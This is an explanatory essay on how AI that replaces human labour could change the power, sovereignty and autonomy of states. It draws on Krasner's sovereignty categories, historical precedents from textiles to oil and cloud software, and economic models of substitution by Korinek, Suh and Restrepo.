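# How AI that replaces human labour changes the power and sovereignty of states

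## What do national power, sovereignty and labour substitution mean?

National power is a state's capacity to get what it wants, at home and against the wishes of other states. For most of history, it has depended on how many people a state could tax and enlist as soldiers, and on how skilled they were. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some work that only people could once do, and firms in the United States and China dominate its development. If AI takes over enough work, a state could become strong with few workers. Even a state with many workers could come to depend on a foreign supplier for work its citizens used to do. Writers use "power", "sovereignty" and "autonomy" loosely, often interchangeably, and much of their disagreement depends on which one they are discussing.

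### Power as resources and as influence

Political scientists use "power" to mean either resources or influence. Resources include population, economic output, technology and armed forces. Influence is getting another state to do what it otherwise would not have done. Resources help a state gain influence, but even a large advantage in resources can bring little influence. The United States far exceeded North Vietnam in population, economic output and technology, but could not make it stop fighting for control of the south.

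The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* that gross figures such as population and gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output) are misleading measures of national power because they count a country's assets without subtracting its liabilities. People produce, but they also need food, policing and care, and only what remains can pay for a navy or a research programme. Britain defeated China in the war that began in 1839, even though China had many times Britain's population and, by most estimates, a larger total output. Output per head alone is also a poor measure of power. Luxembourg is among the richest countries per person, but it has fewer than a million people.

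One rough remedy is to multiply the two. A measure of this kind, the "Beckley formula", appears in the Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026), a small component of the Australian think tank's index of national power:

power score = GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

If two countries each produce $2 trillion a year, but one has 200 million people and the other 40 million, the smaller population gives the second country five times the score. A country that doubles both its output and its population doubles its score, but one that doubles its output with machines and no extra people quadruples it. AI that replaces workers would therefore matter to anyone who measures power this way, although the formula is a crude proxy and the calculation assumes that the state can actually obtain what the machines produce.

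### Four senses of sovereignty

Sovereignty differs from power. Luxembourg has little power but is legally as sovereign as the United States. The American political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four meanings of sovereignty in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001).

*International legal sovereignty* means that other states recognise a territory as an independent entity that can sign treaties. Zaire kept it through the 1990s, although its government had lost effective control of the country.

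*Westphalian sovereignty* is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's own affairs. The communist states of eastern Europe had recognition during the Cold War but lacked this, because the Soviet Union had imposed their regimes and penetrated their institutions. (Krasner's 2001 article renames it "Vattelian", after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, on the ground that the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 had almost nothing to do with the idea. The older name has stuck.)

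*Domestic sovereignty* covers how authority is organised inside a state and how well it works. A failed state, such as Somalia in the late 1990s, has neither a legitimate government nor an effective one.

*Interdependence sovereignty* is a state's control over the goods, money, people, ideas and diseases that cross its border. A government that cannot stop drug smuggling has lost some of this control, even though nobody disputes its right to stop the smuggling.

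A state can lose one of these kinds of sovereignty and keep another, which is why Krasner calls them "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". Somalia could not police its borders, but it could keep its Westphalian sovereignty as long as no outsider tried to shape its authority structures. Members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty to sign treaties that set up a court with authority over them, and so voluntarily gave up some of their Westphalian sovereignty.

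*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies Krasner's four senses of sovereignty to AI. Some of these senses fit AI well. When South Korea's data protection authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data abroad, it was defending control over what crosses the country's border, which is interdependence sovereignty. The paper's example of domestic sovereignty is Indigenous nations in Canada, which claim ownership and control of data about themselves against the federal government. Its examples of international legal sovereignty are alliances such as the group of small states for which Singapore and Rwanda wrote a guide to AI policy.

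The Westphalian example is less convincing. OpenAI's model GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which contradicts the South Korean government's position, and the episode spurred Korean efforts to build national models. Krasner's definition requires authority, and a chatbot's answer gives no foreigner authority over a Korean ministry. Its influence is still a real worry, because it may well shape what Koreans believe.

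### Autonomy

A good deal of what governments fear from foreign AI falls outside all four senses. Suppose that a recognised, well-run state with firm control of its borders pays its pensions through an AI system rented from abroad. No foreign official sits in its ministries. Its parliament can lawfully vote to ban the provider tomorrow. If nobody else can get the pensions out next month, the right to do so is intact and nearly useless. What the state has lost is *autonomy*: the practical ability to choose a policy and carry it out. (Krasner uses "autonomy" more narrowly, for the absence of outside authority, which makes it almost the same thing as Westphalian sovereignty. The wider sense is the useful one here, since dependence can bite without any outside authority at all.)

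Current policy writing on "AI sovereignty" is mostly about autonomy under another name. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, define it as a spectrum of strategies to strengthen a country's capacity for independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, go further and write an index:

S = w<sub>D</sub>D + w<sub>C</sub>C + w<sub>M</sub>M + w<sub>N</sub>N

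Here D, C, M and N stand for a country's capacity in data, compute (the chips and data centres that run AI), models, and norms (fit with local languages and values), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w add up to 1 and express a government's priorities. In this framework, data and compute also reinforce each other, so a country that has both gains more control over its models than its spending on models alone would bring. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to rank countries by the result, and the weights are a matter of choice. Still, the equation correctly represents autonomy as a matter of degree that can vary between components: a state can have it in chips while lacking it in models.

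### Leverage with and without a threat

In 1956 Britain and France sent troops to seize the Suez Canal. The United States withheld financial support for the pound until Britain agreed to pull out, and Britain pulled out. That is leverage by explicit threat, with a demand, a penalty and a target that knows about both. It fits what Krasner calls coercion, in which a stronger state makes a credible threat and the weaker one may or may not give way. (Krasner's category also takes in unilateral moves that weaken the other side's bargaining position.)

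*Structural economic leverage* is the influence that comes from controlling something others rely on, whether or not anyone makes a demand or threat. The reliance has to be hard to escape, because a buyer with five equally good suppliers has little to fear from any of them. For AI, the *supplier state* is the one with legal power over the provider, and the *user state* is the one whose economy relies on that provider.

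Export controls, by which a government forbids the sale of certain goods abroad, show how the two kinds of leverage overlap. A control puts direct pressure on the state that loses access. Controls can also change governments' plans even when nobody has threatened those governments. Tanner and colleagues observe that export controls have made governments aware of the danger of losing essential technologies and have led them to build their own.

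The same example shows two difficulties with the concept. First, when a supplier influences a user state without threatening it, there is no ultimatum to observe, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the state avoids a quarrel out of fear or agreement. Second, the state may react in a way the supplier does not want, for example by building its own data centres out of worry, to end the supplier's leverage.

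### Assisting a worker and replacing one

How much a user state stands to lose depends on whether AI assists its workers or replaces them. A *labour-augmenting tool* helps a worker produce more, whereas *labour-substituting AI* does a task without the worker. Both kinds are now used in taxi driving.

In December 2019 a technology company gave about 500 taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, free use of AI Navi, a program that predicts where customers will be and suggests a route. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, analysed some 62,000 of the drivers' searches for a fare. Comparing each driver's searches with and without the program, and adjusting for the district and the hour, they found that AI Navi shortened searches by 5% on average. Searches were 7% shorter for less skilled drivers, with no measurable change for the most skilled. Without these adjustments,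 the average search was longer with the program on (15.6 minutes) than off (11.7 minutes), because drivers turned to it when customers were scarce.

Drivers spent about 58% of their working time searching, so the average saving is roughly 3% of a shift. Kanazawa and colleagues reasonably call the program a substitute for worker *skill*. It takes over the job of guessing where the customers are, but every ride still needs a driver.

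Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides without a human driver. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Since 14 October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has also been able to hail one (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). People still clean and repair the cars and give them remote guidance when they get stuck, but the number of rides no longer depends on the number of drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites data from the firm Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing is consistent with replacement but does not rule out other causes.

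If the supplier switched the system off, Yokohama's drivers would go back to guessing where to find customers, and the less skilled among them would take a little longer to find them. A city that used only driverless taxis would have no taxis until it found drivers and vehicles that people can drive. The loss grows with the share of the work that the machine does and with the time it takes to bring workers back. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and its size matters a good deal here.

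### How AI labour reaches its users

AI labour depends on chips. American firms design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, as Singh and Sengupta note. Each chip needs a processor, stacks of fast memory and a special packaging process that joins them. Four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging in 2025, measured by value, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Companies install the chips in data centres and use some of them to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until it performs well. The model also needs chips whenever it does any work. Most customers rent access to a model, sending requests over the internet and paying by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. The provider, or a government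 with power over it, can end that access at any time. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download and run on other machines. Nobody can take the files back once they have been downloaded. The user still needs chips and electricity, however, and Singh and Sengupta warn that later updates and links to outside services can gradually bring back foreign dependence.

Researchers compare this supply with a workforce using the *worker-equivalent*, the amount of computing that does the work of one person. The result depends heavily on how a person's work is converted into tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, starts from an estimate that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's capacity would equal 80 million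 workers. But GPT-5, then the company's main model, needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to finish a software task that takes a person one hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it applies only to tasks that the model could do.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate from October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at once on frontier models, the most capable of their time, or billions on efficient open models. That range is too wide to support a comparison between one country's machine workforce and another's human one. An agent is also not equivalent to a worker, since it may do more or less than a person would in the same hour. The direction of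 change is much clearer. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

### Two questions

Control of machine labour may change the power and autonomy of states more than control of earlier tools did. Steam engines and computers also raised output, and many states bought them from abroad. AI would differ in kind only if it let output grow without people on a scale that earlier machines never reached, or if it left the states that use it more exposed because the workers who could have taken over again were gone.

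The other question is whether the resulting leverage is a separate sovereignty issue or ordinary economic dependence on a new supplier. On Krasner's definitions, a supplier that gives no orders has no authority inside the user state, so the state keeps its Westphalian sovereignty even if it has very little autonomy left. There is legal and philosophical dispute over whether this is a reason to set the worry aside or a sign that the definitions miss something. Krasner's history also makes it harder to claim that this kind of leverage is new. Committees of foreign bondholders regulated the finances of some Balkan states in the nineteenth century, and by Krasner's account there was never a time when states were free of such intrusions.

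## How did earlier productivity tools change the power of states?

In 1860 Britain had about 2% of the world's people and 40–45% of its modern industrial capacity. Machines had weakened the link between population and power long before AI did. Later tools affected that link in different ways. It helps to compare them by whether they needed local workers, whether users bought or rented them, whether suppliers could disable them after the sale, how fast others could copy them, and how many sectors used them.

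### Textile machines

Parliament tried to protect Britain's lead by law. In 1719 it made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad, after the financier John Law had recruited a few hundred people from Britain to work in France. From 1750 a series of Acts also banned the export of tools and machines. Artisans who emigrated could lose their nationality and property, and recruiters risked a £500 fine and a year in prison.

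People evaded the bans because machines were easy to disguise and skills were invisible. Exporters shipped machines in parts or under false descriptions, and fishermen carried them across the Channel. In February 1825 an MP told the Commons that customs officers found it very hard to tell a banned machine from a permitted one, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Skilled workers were even harder to stop, because a port official could not see whether a man was a cutler or a labourer. One cutler, Samuel Mearbeck, reached Boston with his tools and said that American customs officers there asked him how he had got away (cited in Jeremy, 1977, *Damming the Flood*).

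In 1824 a House of Commons committee concluded, in resolutions printed in Hansard, that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to keep a determined artisan in the country. It also found that some artisans abroad wanted to come home but stayed away because they expected to be punished under the emigration ban. Parliament lifted the ban that June.

The ban on exporting machines lasted another nineteen years, largely because textile manufacturers wanted it. According to Hansard, petitioners told the Commons in June 1825 that exclusive possession of machinery gave British manufacturers immense advantages over foreign ones. Hansard also records an opponent of the ban arguing in December 1826 that it drove Britain's most useful machinists abroad. Meanwhile the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, granted exceptions. It received 2,098 applications for export licences between 1825 and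 1843 and refused only about a tenth. Parliament repealed the ban in 1843. Jeremy, who studied the Board's papers, judges that the policy had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

Even so, copying was slow. Belgium began to industrialise by the 1820s, France after 1830 and Germany after 1850. Some of the best evidence on the delay comes from the iron trade. Georges Dufaud, a French ironmaster, visited Britain's largest ironworks in 1817 and from 1820 brought over some fifty British workers, most of them puddlers, who stirred molten iron to purify it. He later told a government inquiry that his French puddlers wasted more fuel and iron because they had taken up the work at 22 to 25 years old. He expected their children to be as good as the English. His timescale was roughly right, as Britain's share of the combined manufacturing output of Britain, France, Germany and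 the United States fell from 45% in 1825–34 to 35% in 1875–84.

A Belgian mill owner who had bought a British machine and trained people to run it no longer needed Britain, and nobody there could switch the machine off.

### India's weavers

In an essay against British dependence on foreign AI, Kingston (2025) writes that "Bengal's past is Britain's future". He attributes the ruin of Indian weaving to lost sovereignty, the power of the East India Company, and automation overseas. Economic historians have tried to separate the effects of these causes.

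British spinning machines alone would probably have taken most of India's export trade. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton in India took about 10,000 hours of work, according to Ideas for India's *Falling behind* (2018). Crompton's mule, introduced in about 1780, cut that to 2,000 hours, and by 1825 an automatic version needed 125. British wages were about five times Indian ones, so the labour in a pound of British yarn cost about the same as in Indian yarn with the first mule (2,000 × 5 = 10,000), and about a sixteenth as much by 1825 (125 × 5 = 625). This leaves out the cost of the machines and the raw cotton, but the gap is very large.

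The wage gap also explains why the machines appeared in Britain. Broadberry and Gupta, in *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*, point out that nobody could have made money using Indian methods at British wages. British manufacturers therefore had to save labour or stay out of the trade.

The order in which India lost its markets fits this account. Indian goods disappeared first from Britain, then from other export markets, and met serious competition at home only from about 1830. India lost its markets for yarn before those for cloth, and spinning was also the first process in which machines made a dramatic difference. Lancashire cloth pulled decisively ahead in West Africa after the Napoleonic Wars, although British rule in Bengal gave West African buyers no reason to prefer it. Weavers who sold within India were protected for longer by distance. Broadberry and Gupta cite one estimate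 that Britain's share of the Indian market was 10% in 1850 and peaked at 60% in 1880–84.

Kingston also points to the tariffs that shielded British firms. Britain banned printed Indian calicoes in 1701, and in 1721 it banned white ones except for re-export. Broadberry and Gupta think these laws made little difference on balance. Traders evaded them, and to the extent that the laws worked, they reduced the pressure on British producers to innovate.

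Colonial rule did damage in other ways. After conquering Bengal in 1757, the East India Company paid for Bengal's cloth with Bengal's own land taxes instead of silver and gold. It also squeezed out French and Dutch buyers, which weakened weavers' bargaining power. Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008), in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, argue that the break-up of the Mughal empire and a run of droughts also contributed to the decline of Indian industry by making food more expensive, which raised the wages that weavers needed.

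Foreign rule probably mattered most by limiting how India could respond. France kept a tariff of 30% or more on British machine-made lace until 1860, and a French lace industry developed under its protection, with British emigrants working many of the machines. India's government, which answered to London, imposed no comparable tariff. Indian merchants built cotton mills from the 1860s, won back part of the home market without tariff protection, and by the early twentieth century had made cotton the country's second-largest industry. Although they depended on imported machinery and European technicians, they owned the machines.

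This does not make textiles the main reason for India's poverty. Industrial exports were under 5% of India's output even at their peak. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, estimate that Indian output per head fell from over 60% of the British level in 1600 to under 15% in 1871, and the decline began well before the spinning mule or the British conquest.

Kingston's comparison needs some care, because the Indian weavers lost their customers to machines they never used, whereas a state that rents AI fears losing a tool it uses every day. Both can happen to the same country, but the remedies differ. If foreign AI undercuts a country's accountants, a national data centre will not by itself bring their clients back. Services make up about four-fifths of the British economy, so this kind of competition could affect a much larger share of it than Lancashire's mills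 affected of India's. But Britain, unlike colonial India, can set its own tariffs and laws.

### Oil

Oil is a better precedent for dependence, because its users burn it and must keep buying more. Between 1950 and 1970, its share of energy use rose from 14% to 56% in Western Europe and from 5% to 70% in Japan, according to Bamberg's *British Petroleum and Global Oil 1950–1975*. Neither had much oil of its own. At the start of that period, seven companies, five of them American, produced nearly 90% of internationally traded crude and owned over 70% of the trade's refining and marketing capacity.

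These companies usually held concessions rather than owning the countries' land. A concession gave a company the exclusive right to look for oil and extract it, sometimes across a whole country. The company that became BP held a concession covering most of Iran, and from 1914 the British government was its majority shareholder. The companies also controlled each step from the well to the petrol pump, so little crude was traded on an open market where a producing state could have sold its own.

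Iran's parliament nationalised the oil industry in March 1951, but legal ownership was worth little without control of the rest of the supply chain. Production came almost to a standstill as British technicians left, while Britain imposed a worldwide embargo on Iranian oil and froze Iran's money in London (Country Studies, *Mossadeq and Oil Nationalization*). In August 1953, a coup in which the United States and Britain played a key part removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, and effectively ended the nationalisation (Painter and Brew, 2023, *The Oil Issue in Iran*).

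Twenty years later, oil-producing states won control of much of their oil. MERIP's *OPEC's Decade* (1984) reports that the international companies' ownership share of world oil production fell from 94% in 1970 to 41% in 1981. By 1980, state oil companies were producing and marketing well over half of the crude for sale on world markets. *Nationalizing Oil in the 1970s* concludes that control over reserves mattered more than private control over technology, management and capital.

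OPEC, the oil exporters' group, set prices from 1973, but its members still had less than 8% of the non-communist world's refining capacity in the early 1980s. The companies that had once owned the crude kept buying much of it. Some of the new contracts also gave governments less authority than they appeared to, because, as Yew and colleagues note, a state that could not scrutinise a company's operations had only token authority over it.

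The 1973 oil embargo, the best-known use of oil as a weapon, was less effective than its reputation suggests. From October 1973 to March 1974, Arab producers refused to sell oil to the United States and the Netherlands because they supported Israel. Resources for the Future's *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago* calls the embargo largely symbolic. Oil from one exporter is a close substitute for oil from another, so traders could send other cargoes to the embargoed countries. The damage came from the price of oil, which more than tripled in real terms for all importers, including countries friendly to the Arab producers.

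High prices then weakened the producers. Companies drilled in Alaska and the North Sea, importers learned to use less oil, and OPEC's share of non-communist production fell from over 65% in the early 1970s to under 50% a decade later. When the companies thought Nigerian oil was too expensive in 1982, they bought elsewhere. Importing governments also built reserves. Members of the International Energy Agency have agreed since 1974 to keep emergency stocks, and net importers must now hold at least 90 days' worth of imports.

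States that rent foreign AI are in the position of oil importers such as Japan or Western Europe, not of Iran, although writers on "sovereign AI" often compare them with Iran. Yew and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that oil companies came to a country for something it had, whereas AI companies come to sell. Nationalisation is therefore a weaker remedy. A government could seize a foreign data centre on its soil, but it would still need the models, replacement chips and engineers. Iran's wells stopped because the people needed to run them were free to leave. Machine labour also cannot be stockpiled like a 90-day supply of oil, so a state that wants a reserve has to keep chips and a model that it can run itself.

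### Electricity, computers and the case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a state's rise usually depends more on how widely it adopts a new technology than on control of the machine or the well, which gave the advantage in the examples so far. On the older view, a state rises by dominating the new industries of its time and collecting the profits before rivals catch up. Ding focuses instead on general-purpose technologies, which are useful almost everywhere, keep improving, and bring their full benefits only after firms have changed the way they work. These technologies take decades to spread, so getting one into a great many ordinary businesses matters more than inventing it a few years before rivals do. To spread it that widely, a country needs large numbers of competent engineers and technicians more than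 it needs a few brilliant inventors.

He tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery for one trade after another. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, while the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and overtook Britain as the leading economy. In the third, Japan looked likely to take the lead, and its firms sold about half of the world's semiconductors by the late 1980s. But it never overtook the United States, where firms used computers across more of the economy and universities trained more people in software.

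Electricity came too late to explain much of America's rise before 1914. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied under 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one turning shaft, and replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building around the flow of work. Many owners put off these changes until their old plant wore out, and electric motors did not supply more than half of factory power until around 1920.

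Delays of this length were normal. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), traced 15 technologies across 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster.

Ding's theory is encouraging for states that did not invent AI, since it implies that they could gain more from using it well than its inventors gain from being first. But three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and each outcome has rival explanations. Japan's stock and property markets, for example, crashed after 1989 and its population aged, which would have slowed its economy whatever it did with computers. The theory also assumes that latecomers can get the technology and keep it, which was a fair assumption for machine tools and electricity.

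Singh and Sengupta cite the historian Thomas Hughes on how electricity grids that began under state control joined into regional and international networks. But most countries kept the bulk of their power stations at home, where the government could take over any that foreigners owned, as Mexico's did in 1960. Governments have less control over imported electricity, because the exporter can cut it off. In May 2022, Russia stopped selling electricity to Finland, where Russian imports had met about a tenth of demand. Finland covered the gap from its own plants and from Sweden.

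Computers have moved back and forth between ownership and rental. In the early decades IBM, the dominant American maker, mostly leased its machines, and a 1956 antitrust settlement required it to offer them for sale as well. Both leased and purchased computers stood in the customer's building and ran on the customer's electricity. A supplier state could refuse to provide more computers. In the 1960s the United States denied France large computers that it wanted for its nuclear weapons programme, but the computers already in France kept running. The French government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a subsidised attempt to build a national computer industry, which never produced a lasting rival to IBM.

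Cloud software removed that protection because it runs in the supplier's data centre. Three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold about two-thirds of the world cloud computing market, according to a figure that Yew and colleagues cite. In October 2019 Adobe, which sells design software by subscription, announced that it would close every account in Venezuela to comply with an American sanctions order. Within weeks the US government granted Adobe a licence, and the company kept the service going. Losing it would have seriously inconvenienced Venezuela's designers, but they would have kept their design skills.

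### Where labour-substituting AI fits

Most AI reaches its users through the cloud, so they risk being cut off, as the 2026 suspension of foreign access to American frontier models confirmed. States already faced the same risk with earlier cloud software.

AI differs from earlier tools mainly in how fully it could replace workers. Textile machines cut the labour needed to spin a pound of yarn by a factor of 80, but workers still had to tend them. Until recently, every oil-powered lorry had a driver. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced operators outright, but only in one occupation. If AI did the same across many occupations at once, it could still be switched off, as cloud software can, but there would no longer be people able to take over the work. No earlier tool combined these two risks on a large scale.

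AI that replaces labour would also challenge Ding's theory. If a shortage of trained people has always limited how fast technology spreads, a tool that needs fewer of them might spread faster and help countries with weak universities catch up. Access to the tool would then matter more than the skills to use it. But electrification was slow because factories had to be redesigned, and firms may need just as many capable people to reorganise themselves around AI. Nobody knows yet which effect will be stronger.

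AI also differs from any single precedent in how it can be copied, because its models are easier to copy than its chips. Open-weight models have followed frontier models within months, far faster than Dufaud's puddlers learned their trade. The advanced chips that run them are at least as hard to copy as anything Britain tried to keep at home, and customs officers can recognise a shipment of chips more easily than they can recognise a skilled artisan.

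| Question | Textile machines | Oil | Electricity | Computers and cloud software | Labour-substituting AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it need local workers? | Yes, with skills that took years to learn | Yes, to run whatever the oil powered | Yes | Yes | No match: no worker for the tasks it takes over completely |
| Did users buy or rent it? | Bought | Bought, again and again | Bought the equipment; paid for current by the unit | Leased, then mostly bought, computers; rent cloud software | Matches cloud software: mostly rented. An open-weight model is closer to a bought machine |
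| Could the supplier stop it after the sale? | No | Only future deliveries; stocks softened the blow | Not a plant inside the country; imported current, yes | Not a computer on the premises; cloud software, yes | Matches cloud software: yes, at once. An open-weight model on local chips, no |
| How fast could others copy it? | Over decades | Not at all, but new fields and saving fuel cut reliance within about ten years | Over decades | Years for programs; decades for the best chips | Partial match: months for models, but chips as slow as before |
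| How many sectors used it? | Few at first, mainly cloth | Most, through transport, heat and chemicals | Nearly all | Nearly all | Potential match with electricity and computers, though use is still uneven |

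## What changes when machines replace workers instead of assisting them?

Suppose Country P has 100 million workers and enough computing power to run 5 million machine workers, while Country Q has 10 million workers and can run 150 million machine workers. Each machine worker does as much as one person. Which country produces more depends on whether the machines can do jobs alone or need people to work with them.

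### What the two countries produce

If a machine can do everything a person can, the two are perfect substitutes and output is their sum:

output = H + M

State P has 100 million human workers (H) and 5 million machine workers (M), so it produces 100 + 5 = 105. Q produces 10 + 150 = 160, with 10 million human workers and 150 million machine workers. If Q doubles its machines, it produces 310 without adding any people.

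Now suppose that every product needs some human work and some machine work, and that neither can easily stand in for the other. A simple formula for such complements is:

output = 2HM ÷ (H + M)

Q now produces 18.75, and doubling its machines raises that only to 19.35. No amount of computing can lift it above 20, because Q runs short of people. P's ceiling is 200. P starts at only 9.5, since it has few machines, but doubling them takes it to 18.2. Extra computing is worth much more to the country that has the people to go with it. (The two formulas use different scales, so comparing 160 with 18.75 makes no sense. What matters is how much each country gains from more machines.)

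The formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch to an input when it gets cheaper. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and 0.5 in the second formula. At 0.5, if machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers, firms use only about 5% more machines per worker, so machines' share of total spending falls. If the elasticity is above 1, that share rises as machines get cheaper.

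The elasticity therefore also affects who gets the income. Suppose firms compete and pay each worker and each machine what one more worker or machine would add to output. Q's workers then receive 6% of national income if machines are perfect substitutes, and 94% if they are complements. After Q doubles its machines, these shares become 3% and 97%.

Wages can rise even as workers' share of income shrinks. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI has this effect when the elasticity of substitution is between 1 and about 3. Above that range, both wages and labour's share fall. Economists disagree about whether the real elasticity is above or below 1, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that it may not be stable.

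### When machines can do some tasks but not others

A single elasticity for the whole economy does not show how many tasks machines can do, which matters more. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this directly in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do every task a person can. They divide all work into small tasks that differ in complexity. People can do any of them, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. A machine is a perfect substitute for a person on any task it can do. But the tasks complement each other, so extra bookkeeping does not make up for a shortage of electricians.

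While machines can do only some tasks, people concentrate on the rest and earn more than a machine would. They lose this premium once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches M ÷ (H + M), where H is the number of human workers and M the number of machine workers. So few tasks then require people that some people do tasks machines can also do, and one more person adds exactly as much output as one more machine. For Q, with 10 million human workers and 150 million machine workers, the threshold is 150 ÷ 160, or about 94% of tasks. The threshold does not depend on how strongly the tasks complement each other.

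Putting Q into Korinek and Suh's equation, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, gives these outputs:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output with 150 million machine workers | Output with 300 million | Ceiling with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5 | 38.7 | 40 |
| 90% | 156 | 270 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 160 | 310 | 100,000 |
| 100% | 160 | 310 | None |

The top row uses the complements formula again, at twice the scale. P, with its 5 million machine workers, produces 105 in every row because its people can do whatever its machines cannot.

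Q's output overtakes P's when machines can do about 76% of tasks. At 90%, Q produces nearly as much as it would with full automation and the same number of machines. A small country could therefore outproduce a large one well before AI can do everything, if the large one buys less computing. Population would still limit how much each could produce, since P's maximum possible output is ten times Q's at any level of automation below 100%.

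Whether an improvement in AI helps or hurts workers can also depend on which of its abilities improves. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models problems that need two kinds of knowledge, with AI stronger than people in one and weaker in the other. If people and AI can fully combine what they know, progress where AI is already strong raises wages, while progress where it is weak lowers them. A lawyer might gain if AI gets even better at finding precedents, but lose if it catches up in judging which argument will persuade a court. If people and AI cannot combine their knowledge at all, progress where AI is weak can also raise wages.

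### Restrepo's model of an economy that no longer needs workers

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens in the long run if AI can do all work and computing keeps growing. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing into every kind of useful work. Some kinds of work may take so much computing that people remain cheaper.

The model separates two kinds of work. *Bottleneck work* is work that the economy cannot grow indefinitely without: unless its quantity also grows without limit, its value does. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods, scientific research and national security. *Accessory work* can stay fixed while everything else grows, without becoming ever more valuable. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and the work of judges. (The name comes from a July 2025 draft by Restrepo. The October version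 calls it "supplementary".)

Computing eventually takes over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that only people produced energy while machines did everything else. As the number of machines grew, energy would become scarcer relative to other goods, and its price would rise. Once that price exceeded the cost of the computing needed to produce energy, someone would automate the work. People could still work in energy, but their labour would no longer limit the supply.

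If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

output = A × (C + R)

C is all the computing the economy has, R is the computing it would take to do what its people do, and A is what one unit of computing produces. Accessory work that nobody automates adds a limited amount to output. Measured in worker-equivalents, with A set to 1, the formula is the H + M of the two countries. Restrepo shows that an economy can reach this state even if people and machines start out as strong complements.

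The formula also limits wages. If the computing that can do an accountant's work costs $20,000 a year, no employer will pay a human accountant more than that for the same work. The wage does not fall to zero, because the computing that would replace the accountant has other uses. People in accessory work that nobody automates earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, so employers have no reason to replace them.

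Labour's share of income tends to zero because R stays fixed while C grows. Q's workers receive 6% of income with 150 million machine workers, and would receive under 1% with 1.5 billion.

That limit may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. On those figures, which date from 2023 or earlier, the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This probably understates what they can do, because a machine may need far less computing than a brain does for the same task. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce alone was far higher.

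Restrepo raises the possibility that most human work will not be worth automating, but Fortune (2026) reported this as a definite claim. Whether this happens depends on how much of today's work is accessory, which nobody has measured. If none of it is accessory, AI ends up doing some of every kind of work.

### Would wages fall?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a town without AI, work as they used to, and produce more than they were earning outside it. Total output would then rise, so the economy must have been wasting their labour, which should not happen in a competitive market. The argument covers only workers' total earnings, so those in particular occupations could still lose a great deal.

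The argument is based on the assumption that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the town also needs land and electricity, it has to outbid the data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but expects AI to help increase the supply of both.

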